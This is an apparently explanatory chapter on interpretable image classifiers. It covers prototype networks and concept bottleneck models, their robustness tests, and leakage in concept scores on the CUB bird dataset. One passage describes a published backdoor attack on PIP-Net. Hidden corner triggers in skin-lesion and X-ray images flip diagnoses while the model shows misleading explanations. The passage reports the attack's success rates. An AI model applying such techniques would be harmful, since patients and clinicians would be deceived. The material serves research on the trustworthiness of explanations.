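Researchers have also built prototype models on vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, represents each one as a list of numbers called a token, and repeatedly mixes information between tokens. In ProtoViT, a prototype consists of up to four tokens. The model finds the best-matching tokens in the new image and adds up their cosine similarities to the prototype's tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a perfect match on four tokens scores 4. Like ProtoPNet, ProtoViT projects its prototypes onto real training patches.

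### Does "this" look like "that"?

The explanation "this head looks like that head" is useful only if the network's measure of similarity matches the reader's. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) looked for patches that ProtoPNet rates as similar but people do not, and for patches that people find similar but ProtoPNet rates as different.

For the first test, they took correctly classified images of birds and added noise too faint for a person to notice, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They chose the noise by gradient descent so that a prototype would match some other part of the image. In one case, a head prototype matched the bird's head before the noise was added and its stomach afterwards, with a higher score.

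To measure how often this works, they took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes. A photograph counted as a success if at least one prototype moved. They then repeated the test on networks trained on deliberately disturbed images, a common defence called adversarial training.

| Encoder | Training | Accuracy on clean photographs | Photographs with a moved prototype |
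|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

The defence helps a good deal, but it lowers accuracy by about 20 points. Almost any neural network is vulnerable to this kind of noise, which has to be added deliberately. Hoffmann and colleagues call this result "not overly surprising".

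Their second test is more worrying because it relies on a difference in image compression that could easily arise in practice, when photographs come from different sources. They picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved those training images as heavily compressed JPEG files, a change people barely notice. The table gives the accuracy on test images with the same compression and on the originals.

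| Encoder | Same compression as in training | Original test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The networks evidently learned to use the compression marks, which narrow the choice from 200 species to 100. If the ResNet-18 version was still right about 80% of the time on the 100 uncompressed species, its accuracy on the other 100 must have fallen to roughly 9%.

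The explanations did not reveal this. They still showed a wing next to a similar wing, so a reader would naturally conclude that the network had recognised the feathers. When the researchers removed the compression from a test image, the similarity scores dropped sharply and different prototypes ranked highest. The compression played much the same role as the "portable" label on the chest X-rays, except that the label was visible.

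This problem is fairly easy to fix once someone suspects that compression is the cause. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of all the training images, regardless of species. The ResNet-18 version then scored 76.3% on original images and 74.7% on compressed ones, and its similarity scores became much steadier, though they still varied.

Even without noise or compression, a match doesn't show what the two patches have in common, which could be colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a further explanation to each ProtoPNet prototype. This is useful, but it adds a post-hoc explanation to a model that was supposed to make such explanations unnecessary.

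### Is the highlighted region the one that counts?

ProtoPNet's boxes are based on the assumption that each grid cell describes the part of the photograph at the same position. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but its receptive field is much larger, so a box's score can depend on pixels outside the box.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measure this directly. They find the best-matching prototype for a photograph and draw a box around the highest 10% of its similarity values. Then they use gradient descent to change only the pixels outside the box so that the prototype's score falls. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, it couldn't change, but in one example it drops by 75%.

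They also check whether the box moves:

$$\text{location change} = 1 - \frac{\text{area common to both boxes}}{\text{area covered by either box}}.$$

If a box of 60 by 60 pixels moves 30 pixels to the right, the old and new boxes share 1,800 of the 5,400 pixels they cover together, so the location change is 1 − 1,800/5,400, or about 0.67. Two other measures are the number of prototypes from other classes that overtake the original one and the amount of accuracy the model loses.

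These are worst-case tests, since an opponent chooses the changes. They show that pixels outside the box can affect the score, but not that they had much effect on it in the original photograph. Still, a reader who sees a box around a head will assume that the network used the head, and the tests show that this isn't guaranteed.

Sacha and colleagues propose a fix that works with any model of this type. During training, each image goes through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region hidden. Training penalises any difference between the similarity maps from the two passes. They also cover random rectangles in half of the training images, which encourages prototypes that depend on small areas. They report that these changes improve the alignment of existing models.

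Another solution is to limit how much of the image can affect each cell. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) describes PixPNet, whose encoder has a restricted receptive field. The paper calculates exactly which pixels can affect each similarity score and shows them to the reader. The field's size is hard to choose because a very small field can't contain a whole beak and a very large one covers most of the bird, so the paper looks for a "Goldilocks" zone between the two.

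Schlinge and colleagues keep the network the same but change how the highlighted area is computed. They trace each similarity score back through the encoder to the pixels that produced it, because enlarging the grid of scores ignores what the encoder does. This seems like an improvement, but it also shows that the highlighted area is a post-hoc explanation of where the scores came from. ProtoPNet makes its prediction from the scores and doesn't use the highlighted area.

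### Birds that match cars

Baniecki and Biecek asked how much the prototypes need to resemble the objects that the model classifies. They first trained ProtoViT normally to recognise the CUB birds. Then they replaced each prototype with the most similar patch from a collection of car photographs and trained the model a little longer. In a milder version, they took the patches from 2,044 photographs of 13 bird species that aren't in CUB.

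| Encoder | Prototypes from the right species | From other birds | From cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the best encoder, the model lost only 1.5 points when it identified birds by their similarity to cars. It recognised one least auklet mainly because the bird's eye matched a car's headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Other matches seemed to depend on colour, such as blue feathers matched with blue paint.

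Similarities to 2,000 car patches can be used to classify birds because they can describe where a photograph lies among the encoder's features. A navigator can likewise work out a ship's position from its distances to several lighthouses, whatever the lighthouses look like. The model then only has to learn final weights that link combinations of similarities to each bird.

The experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the matches make sense, though it doesn't show that a normally trained ProtoViT matches parts for bad reasons. No honest developer would use cars, and any reader would notice them. The swap would be much harder to notice with the other birds, because a small patch of a brown wing looks plausible next to almost any brown bird. PIP-Net is safe from this particular attack because it has no stored prototypes to replace.

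The same researchers also attacked PIP-Net with a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's answer whenever an image contains a certain mark, called the trigger. Their triggers were four small patterns, placed in a random corner of skin lesion images or bone X-rays. The attacker needs to influence the model's training. In one version, the training rewards the model for giving the opposite diagnosis when a trigger is present while keeping the same explanation. In the other, which they call a red herring, the explanation changes too and can show convincing evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

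Across two medical collections and three encoders, the first version of the attack reversed the diagnosis for 75–91% of images with a trigger, and the red herring did so for 78–97%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to about six points. The most successful attack, a red herring on skin lesions, worked on 97.3% of images with a trigger, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 87.6%.

Inspecting every prototype wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because the patches that illustrate them come from images without triggers. When the attack failed, it was often because the explanation highlighted the trigger, so explanations can sometimes serve as a warning. Baniecki and Biecek expect models with human-labelled concepts to be harder to manipulate this way, but they didn't attack one.

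### How the designs compare

Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on 22 measures, whereas most papers on prototype models report accuracy and a few attractive examples. All three models used the same encoder (ResNet-50) and the same 7 by 7 grid. The CUB figures in this table are lower than those in the original papers because the researchers didn't try to maximize accuracy.

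| | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% |
| Prototypes in use | 2,000 | 205 | 858 |
| Prototypes active in an average image | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |
| Negative weights per positive weight | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0 |

A prototype counts as active if its score is more than a tenth of the highest score in the image. By that measure, two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes are active in a typical bird photograph, and an explanation that shows the top five leaves out more than 1,300 of them. But more than 99% of the final weights are practically zero, so only about 14 prototypes affect each species' score. A patient reader could look at all 14 comparisons for the winning species, but would need to look at about 14 more to find out why the runner-up lost.

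ProtoPNet also learned negative weights during the refit, even though the researchers started those weights at zero. About one in five of its remaining weights was negative, so some of its reasoning still has the form that Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Removing the supposed background prototypes lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy on CUB from 70.2% to 69.1%, which is within the variation between runs. On a collection of animal photographs with several labels each, accuracy fell more, from 43.9% to 40.6%. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that the network was using these prototypes, and they doubt that the procedure removes only background prototypes.

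PIP-Net did best on most of the other measures too. Its prototypes responded to clearly different places in the image, while ProtoPNet's overlapped and seemed to encode general shapes and colours. PIP-Net was also the most stable when the researchers slightly changed the brightness, colour, sharpness and compression of the images, as expected of a model that trains on pairs of altered images.

PIP-Net doesn't do best on every measure. ProtoPNet's highlighted areas covered less background than those of the other two models. On a set of ten animal classes, about 71 PIP-Net prototypes were active in each image, compared with three or four for ProtoPool. Sharing prototypes may work better when the classes differ in obvious ways than when they look alike, as 200 kinds of bird do.

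None of these measures tests whether a person would agree that two matched patches look alike. A prototype can be stable, sparse and well separated from the others and still respond to something that a person doesn't notice.

### Work since 2025

In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers on part-prototype models from leading conferences and journals. The number of papers per year rose until 2023 and then fell. They suggest the difficulty of the open problems may be one reason, although their selection method could be another. The main problem they identify is the number and quality of the prototypes. A model with fewer prototypes is easier to read, but adding more allows each one to stand for something more specific.

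The survey also describes several attempts to make the prototypes clearer. One method shows several patches for each prototype so the reader can look for what they have in common. Another, LucidPPN, treats colour separately from other visual features. Some researchers have people inspect the prototypes and remove those that show the wrong thing. This is probably the most direct approach, but it fails when a prototype represents two things at once, because people can't easily decide whether to keep it.

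The clearest progress in 2026 concerns the location of the evidence. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) presents a transformer model that divides an object into parts and compares each part with a prototype for each class. Part k adds

$$z_k = s\, w_k\,\big(\cos(f_k, P_k) - 1\big)$$

to the class score, where $f_k$ describes the part in the image, $P_k$ is the prototype, $w_k$ is the share of the object that the part covers, and s is a learned scale. A perfect match adds zero and anything else subtracts. If s is 10, a head that covers 20% of a bird and has a cosine similarity of 0.9 costs the class 0.2 points. A wing that covers 50% and has a similarity of 0.6 costs it 2 points. Pairs of parts contribute in the same additive way.

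Each term depends only on the patches that the explanation credits for it, so changing pixels elsewhere can't affect it. That removes the misalignment that Sacha and colleagues measured. The explanation also subtracts the average for the next three classes from each of the winning class's terms, and the differences add up exactly to the winning class's lead over that average. But the similarity is still a cosine between learned features, so even when a score is guaranteed to come from the wing, the explanation doesn't show what about the wing was similar.

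*Beyond $L_2$* (2026) deals with how the model combines its evidence. It points out that many prototype networks share one form,

$$a_j = \max_{\text{cells } l} \text{sim}(z_l, p_j), \qquad \text{prediction} = \arg\max W^{\top} a,$$

and differ mainly in how they calculate the similarity. It uses this to extend a method called abductive latent explanation to more designs. An abductive explanation is a set of facts that is sufficient to fix the prediction, like the sufficient reasons for a rule list. For a prototype network, that could replace the usual top five matches, which may not be enough to determine the answer. The facts are still about learned features, though, so they have the same gap between what the network compares and what a person sees.

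*Context-Aware Interpretable Representations for Retrieval and Graph Convolutional Network Classification* (Almeida, Kawai and colleagues, 2026) returns to comparing whole images. It leaves the encoder unchanged and chooses stored images that cover the collection without too much repetition. Each CUB photograph is described by its similarity to 256 of these examples. Two images count as similar when their lists of nearest neighbours agree, after some correction of those lists. Every number in the description refers to a complete photograph that a person can look at, so the explanation doesn't rely on a box that could be in the wrong place. However, the description is less detailed because it doesn't show which part of the bird matched.

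## Can a model name what it sees before it decides?

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named properties, such as "red body" or "crest", and then predicts the label from that list alone. The second step can be easy to check, and a person who notices a wrong property can correct it and get a new prediction. But the scores the model gives these properties often carry more information than the property names suggest. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the properties people had marked in photographs of birds were enough to identify the species only 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used concept models exceed 70%.

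### Four concepts and one correction

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) built such models for two tasks. One was grading arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was identifying the 200 species in CUB using 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

The model has two parts. The first, g, turns the image into a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. The second, f, turns those scores into a label:

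$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

The second part is usually a single linear layer, though it can also be a set of logical rules.

Here is an invented example with four concepts and two species of red bird. A northern cardinal has a crest, a black face and a cone-shaped bill, and a summer tanager has none of these. The photograph shows a cardinal with its crest lowered, so the model gives "crest" a score of only 0.10.

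| Concept | Score | Weight for cardinal | Adds | Weight for tanager | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red body | 0.95 | 2 | 1.90 | 2 | 1.90 |
| Crest | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 | −2 | −0.20 |
| Black face | 0.60 | 2 | 1.20 | −1 | −0.60 |
| Cone-shaped bill | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | −1 | −0.70 |
| Constant | | | −4.00 | | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.10 | | 0.40 |

The model predicts a tanager, with a probability of 57%. A birdwatcher looks at the photograph, spots the flattened crest and changes the crest score from 0.1 to 1. This adds 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 points to the cardinal's total and subtracts 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 from the tanager's, so the totals become 2.80 and −1.40. The model now predicts a cardinal, with a probability of 98.5%.

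Researchers call such a correction an intervention. Koh and colleagues report that interventions improve accuracy significantly, and a lecture in the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows the error on test images falling as people correct more concepts. The order matters if a person has time to correct only a few. Correcting the crest shifts the balance between the two species by 4.5 points, while raising the bill's score to 1 would shift it by only 0.6. Some versions therefore select which concept a person should check.

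### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training image needs a label y and a list c of true concepts, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The concept loss $L_c$ adds up −log p for every concept that is present and −log(1 − p) for every one that is absent, where p is the model's score. The label loss $L_y$ is −log of the probability that the model gives to the right label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

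- Independent training fits g to minimise $L_c(g(x), c)$ and separately fits f to minimise $L_y(f(c), y)$. The final layer learns from the true concepts.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way and freezes it. It then fits f to minimise $L_y(f(g(x)), y)$, so the final layer learns from the predicted scores.
- Joint training fits both parts at once to minimise $L_y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_c(g(x), c)$. A large λ favours accurate concepts, and a small one favours accurate labels.

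*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) points out that the final layer of an independent model learns from exact zeros and ones but receives probabilities such as 0.6 in use. This mismatch can reduce accuracy. Independent training suits interventions, though, because a corrected concept is exactly 0 or 1, like the values the layer learned from. The other two methods fit the final layer to the first part's own scores, including any quirks in them.

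Koh and colleagues measured a concept error on the birds of 3.4% for independent and sequential training and 3.1% for joint training. Every photograph of a species had the same concept labels, whether or not the bird's legs were in the picture, so a model could get an error this low by recognising the species and assigning its labels.

### Concepts without hand labels

CUB has 312 attribute labels for each photograph, about 3.7 million in all. Few datasets are labeled in this much detail, so most recent models get their concepts from other sources.

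Post-hoc models start with a network that somebody has already trained. (The name refers to when people add the concepts. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the concepts do determine the new model's predictions.) To add the concept "striped", the developer collects some striped and some plain images, runs them through the encoder, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups of features. The direction at right angles to the boundary is the concept direction v, and an image with features z gets the score

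$$s = \frac{v \cdot z}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The developer then trains only a new final layer on these scores. The images that define "striped" can come from a different dataset, so the training images for the main task don't need concept labels.

Label-free models don't need example images either. They rely on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into lists of numbers and produce similar lists for a picture and its caption. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, describe the usual procedure and extend it:

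1. Ask a language model for the most important features for recognising each class, and for things commonly seen around it.
2. Remove concepts that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name, or not strongly present in any of the images.
3. Use CLIP to score every training image against every remaining concept.
4. Train a linear layer on the encoder's features so that each output rises and falls across the images in the same pattern as CLIP's scores for one concept. The measure of agreement cubes the values first, so an image with a value of 3 counts for far more than one with a value of 1.
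5. Train a sparse final layer, so that each class depends on few concepts.

Their extension has two such layers, one for general classes and one for specific ones. The model can use "four legs" to predict a dog and "black and white fur" to predict a border collie. Training penalises it for predicting a cat at the general level and a golden retriever at the specific level.

The language model works from the class names alone, so its list can include things that no photograph shows. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of diet and breeding areas in lists for birds.

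A sparse autoencoder finds the concepts first and names them later. This small network turns the encoder's features into a much longer list of activations, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the features from that list. Because only a few activations can be nonzero for each image, many of them each come to stand for one recognisable thing. But the list can contain thousands of activations, far more than anyone wants to inspect.

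Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, keep only those that a task needs. They first train a black box, the teacher, on the same features. They then add concepts one at a time, each time looking at images where the current concepts explain the teacher's output worst and picking the concept with the highest value of

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^{\top} R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert},$$

where $c_j$ lists the concept's activations across the images and R is the part of the teacher's output that the chosen concepts don't yet explain. During the final training, they randomly cut off the end of the list, so the model learns to predict from the first five concepts as well as from all of them. An easy image may need only a few. They report about a tenth as many concepts as comparable methods use, at an accuracy close to the teacher's. With only a few dozen concepts left, it becomes practical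 to test each proposed name, for example by editing an image to see whether the activation follows colour or shape. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names.

The newest kind replaces the scores with sentences. Cagliyan and colleagues have a multimodal language model write five descriptions of each photograph, delete any class names from them, and train a text classifier on the edited text, so the classifier never receives the image. The table gives accuracies they collected.

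| Concepts come from | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in a trained network (post-hoc) | 77.7% | 58.8% |
| A language model's list, scored by CLIP (label-free) | 87.3% | 58.6% |
| Captions | 96.4% | 76.9% |

Cagliyan and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because the encoders differ. The caption model also benefits from a much newer and larger network. Some other recent concept models score above 84% on CUB.

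### Giving each concept its own axis

CLIP's scores for related concepts tend to rise together. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) shows this with photographs of cats, dogs and cars. The scores for hair, muzzle and tail are strongly correlated, so "tail" gets a high score even for close-ups of a cat's face. Removing "tail" from the concepts a model uses to decide would therefore also remove some of its information about whether the photograph shows a cat.

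Concept whitening, a method from Rudin's research group, tackles this inside the network by giving each concept a separate axis. It is one way to build the disentangled networks that Rudin and colleagues recommend for raw inputs. The first step, whitening, transforms the features so that each has an average of zero and a variance of one, and no two are correlated:

$$\psi(z) = W(z - \mu), \qquad W \Sigma W^{\top} = I,$$

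where μ is the average of the features and Σ contains their variances and correlations. The second step rotates the axes. It chooses perpendicular directions $q_1, q_2, \dots$ that maximise

$$\sum_j \; \text{average of } q_j \cdot \psi(z) \text{ over example images of concept } j.$$

Rotation keeps the features uncorrelated, so the axes stay separate while each one turns towards its own concept.

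Suppose the values for "hair" and "tail" each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Replacing the tail value with (tail − 0.8 × hair)/0.6 removes the correlation. If a close-up of a cat's face has a hair value of 1 and a tail value of 0.8, its new tail value is 0, which is correct because the image shows no tail.

Some concepts, such as wings and feathers, occur together, so whitening's uncorrelated axes can't follow both exactly. Whitening also isn't a bottleneck, because most networks have more axes than named concepts and the later layers use all of them.

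*CHOQOLATE* instead merges concepts whose scores rise together. Each of its eight nodes is a weighted average of concept scores and of the smaller or larger score in each pair, with no negative weights. A node that combines hair, muzzle and tail can be read as something like "furry animal". Because the weights show exactly what each concept contributes, a person can delete a misleading concept without retraining the model. But eight nodes are too few for the 200 species in CUB, where the model's accuracy was 34.2% and the best of the other methods with eight nodes reached 35.8%.

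Concepts can also form a hierarchy. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, describe an image by a path from general to specific:

$$\text{cat} = \text{animal} + (\text{mammal} - \text{animal}) + (\text{cat} - \text{mammal}),$$

where each word stands for its list of numbers in a network like CLIP. Methods that ignore the hierarchy can explain a cat partly by "vehicle", and a path rules that out. But the last step does most of the work, and a reader has to guess what "cat minus mammal" looks like.

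### How 0.93 and 0.97 can give away the answer

Now suppose that two species, A and B, share all their concepts. Both have red bodies, so the true value of "red body" is 1 for each. The model gives this concept a score of about 0.93 for species A and about 0.97 for species B. A person would read either number as "yes". But the final layer can compute

$$200 \times \text{score} - 190,$$

which is −4 for species A and +4 for species B, and convert this into a 1.8% or a 98.2% probability of B. The model now tells the species apart nearly perfectly, and its only stated reason is that both are red. This is leakage: the score contains information about the answer that "red body" doesn't express.

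Joint training encourages the model to score the two species differently. Lowering the score of species A from 0.97 to 0.93 raises that concept's loss from 0.030 to 0.073 for each image of A, or by 0.021 on average if the two species are equally common. Without the difference, the model can only guess between A and B, which gives a label loss of 0.693. With it, the label loss drops to 0.018, so the total loss falls for any λ below about 32. Sequential training doesn't optimize for this difference, but the final layer will use it if the scores happen to contain it.

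Leakage also spoils interventions. Suppose a birdwatcher looks at a bird of species A whose red score is 0.93, sees that the bird is red, and sets the score to 1. The formula now gives +10, so the correction, though accurate, switches the model's prediction from the right species to the wrong one.

The same arithmetic explains why concepts can classify well without meaning anything. Suppose an encoder has two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and we score a bird on two arbitrary concepts, "metallic" as $z_1 + z_2$ and "edible" as $z_1 - z_2$. Adding the scores gives $2z_1$ and subtracting them gives $2z_2$, so the final layer can recover both features. In general, if there are as many random directions as features, a linear layer on the random scores can compute anything that a linear layer on the features could. The prototype model that identified birds by their similarity to cars worked for much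 the same reason.

Even yes-or-no concepts can be meaningless. Eight of them allow 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 species its own random code. If all images of a species have the same code, the network can learn to recognise the species and output its code. The standard concept labels for CUB also give every image of a species the same code, with 112 digits instead of eight. The concepts have sensible names, but the training doesn't require the network to use the named part of the bird.

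### Concepts read from the wrong part of the bird

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined this with saliency maps for the birds and the knee X-rays. According to Saralajew and colleagues, its maps for concepts such as leg colour covered the whole bird. Saliency maps are fairly weak evidence, as Rudin's husky and flute showed, but several later tests cited in the audit point the same way:

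- Huang and colleagues checked whether the evidence for each concept was strongest near the right part. For standard concept models, most concepts failed this test with all eight encoders.
- Raman and colleagues hid parts of each photograph. Concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points, whether they hid the relevant part or an irrelevant one.
- Jeon and colleagues deleted the region that a concept refers to. The scores of label-free models kept 87–90% of their value.

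If a score for "yellow legs" hardly changes when the legs disappear, it is probably measuring how much the bird looks like a species with yellow legs, since it can't be measuring the legs themselves.

### When the list of concepts is too short

Some leakage happens because the concepts leave something out. Using the four concepts in the first example, a model without leakage could not distinguish two red species with crests, black faces and cone-shaped bills. One remedy is a side channel, a set of unnamed features that goes to the final layer along with the concept scores. In post-hoc models, the side channel can be a second classifier that corrects the first.

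A side channel restores accuracy but weakens interventions. In the cardinal example, correcting the crest shifted the balance by 4.5 points and reversed the tanager's lead of 0.3. If a side channel had added 6 points for the tanager, it would still have won by 1.8 after the correction. According to the Cambridge lecture, interventions on such hybrid models don't necessarily work.

Concept embedding models try to keep both benefits. Instead of one number, the final layer receives a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each concept. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, explain that the network computes two embeddings from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability:

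$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\, c_i^{+} + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, c_i^{-}.$$

A person corrects a concept by switching its embedding to $c_i^{+}$ or $c_i^{-}$. But both embeddings come from the image, so two birds with identical probabilities can have quite different embeddings. With 112 concepts and 16 numbers in each embedding, the final layer receives 1,792 numbers, while the reader sees only the 112 probabilities.

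Hill and colleagues use this extra information by training sparse autoencoders on a concept's embeddings to find finer concepts. For example, "contains vegetables" might split into "contains onions" and "contains carrots". A second model then uses both the original and the finer concepts, and people can correct either. This is sensible, but it also confirms that the embedding for "vegetables" contained much more information than the concept's name suggests.

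### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

The audit by Saralajew and colleagues, from October 2026, is the most thorough attempt to trace these effects on the birds. It first compared two sets of labels. In the original set, a single online worker marked the attributes in each photograph. For the standard concept labels, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and applied the result to all of its photographs. The two sets agree on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs, and on 84% where the worker was certain. So a model that correctly predicted what each photograph shows would score about 82% on the standard labels. Standard models score about 95%, which is only possible if they predict properties that are typical of the species but not visible.

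Next, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the workers' labels for each photograph, without the photographs. The best, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the birds. This gives a rough idea of how much the concepts reveal, but it isn't a strict limit, since the workers made mistakes and a yes-or-no label can't record how red a belly is.

The team then froze trained models and fitted a new linear classifier to the concept scores alone. If the new classifier did worse than the model, the model was relying on something outside its scores. They repeated the test with the scores rounded to yes or no.

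| Model | Concept labels used in training | Model's own accuracy | From its scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, joint training | one list per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embeddings | one list per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Bottleneck, joint training | one list per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embeddings | one list per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

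The embedding models lose 7 and 15 points when only their visible scores are available. A classifier fitted to the full embeddings recovers nearly all of that loss, so the missing information is in the embeddings. The ordinary bottleneck loses much less, and part of its loss may come from differences in how the two classifiers learned. Its scores contain nearly all the information it uses, but they also contain far more than the workers' labels do.

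To find out how that information gets in, the researchers built several versions of one model that differed mainly in the size of the receptive field. All the versions below learned from one list per species.

| Area behind each feature | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
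| 17 × 17 pixels | concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Limiting the features to 33 by 33 pixels lowers concept accuracy by 5 points and species accuracy by 29 points. With joint training (last row), the scores predict species better but predict the concepts they are named after much worse.

The length of the feature list turned out to matter as well. An ordinary concept score is a product,

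$$s_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_i,$$

and only the cosine measures how well the features z match the concept's direction $w_i$. In a standard model, a longer z switched on many concepts at once. When the researchers fixed both lengths, accuracy on the species fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy barely changed. The lengths had evidently carried most of the information about the species.

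Small receptive fields also made it possible to check where in the image each score came from. The table shows how often the strongest evidence for a concept was within about 34 pixels of the correct part, in images 224 pixels wide.

| Part | One list per species | One list per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

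When all photographs of a species shared one list of concept labels, the model relied mostly on the head, even for concepts about the body, wings and tail, because the head is the best clue to the species and the species determines every label. Labeling each photograph separately reduces this reliance on the head but doesn't eliminate it, especially for concepts about tails and legs.

Finally, the researchers blurred the part that each concept refers to. In the embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, this lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034, compared with 0.017 for blurring a random area. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a person comparing the scores before and after could not have told why. In the model with small receptive fields, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the score changed far more, by 0.437, compared with 0.082 for a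 random area.

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that accuracy on CUB is weak evidence of whether a model reasons with its concepts. That seems right, although some of their evidence is weaker than the tables suggest. Swapping the encoder may change more than the receptive field. The model with small receptive fields scored 43% with one kind of label and 25% with the other, and both count as "near" 37%, which is generous. The audit also covers only one dataset and didn't test interventions directly.

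### Can leakage be prevented, or should it be?

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.93 and 0.97. These hard concepts leak least when the two parts are trained independently, but Cagliyan and colleagues note that this lowers accuracy considerably. A hard concept also can't represent uncertainty about a bird that is half hidden by a branch. Rounding doesn't remove codes either. In the audit, when every species had its own list, rounding the bottleneck's scores lowered accuracy by only half a point, because the pattern of yeses and noes already identified the species.

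Cagliyan and colleagues call the caption model leakage-free by construction, because the text classifier never receives the pixels and training it can't influence the captions. This blocks the kind of leakage that joint training encourages. But the captioning model may recognise a cardinal and mention a crest that isn't visible, and deleting the word "cardinal" wouldn't remove the mention of the crest. The text classifier is also a neural network that nobody can follow step by step. The researchers explain its decisions post hoc, by deleting phrases and measuring how much the output changes.

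Their test of interventions has a similar weakness. For the 20 bird species that the model most often got wrong, they added the most typical phrase for the correct species to each caption, and accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. This shows that the words affect the prediction, but not that correcting captions by looking at the bird would help, because they chose each phrase by looking up the right answer.

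A more modest response is to measure and report leakage. The audit recommends publishing four things with a model's accuracy: how well its scores alone predict the label, how much more its embeddings reveal, how well the human concept labels predict the label, and whether the scores depend on the right parts of the image. Other researchers have proposed measures based on information theory or on how much irrelevant concepts contribute. None of these measures can show whether the extra information is a problem. For example, a score of 0.6 for "red belly" might leak the species or correctly reflect that the belly is orange.

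Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, one of the inventors of concept embeddings, argued in 2026 that leakage isn't always harmful. When the concepts are incomplete, a model may need some leakage to be both accurate and open to correction, provided the extra information stays in the right place. Saralajew and colleagues agree, and they regard CUB as such a case. For the two red species that share all their concepts, a model can guess, leak or use a fifth concept that tells them apart. The fifth concept is clearly best if somebody can name it. If nobody can, an openly labelled side channel at least lets the reader see that part of the evidence has no name, whereas a score of 0.97 for "red body" hides this.

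## Can rules be applied to learned features?

A decision tree can classify photographs well if it tests an encoder's learned features instead of pixels. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary tree that Bertsimas and colleagues trained on raw pixels got 30.5% of the photographs right. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (*NBDT*, 2020) trained an ordinary tree on the learned features of an 18-layer network, and it got 94.0% right, one percentage point less than the network itself. A person can follow such a tree from test to test, but a test like "feature 317 is above 0.8" is no more informative than a test on one pixel's red value unless somebody knows what feature 317 responds to.

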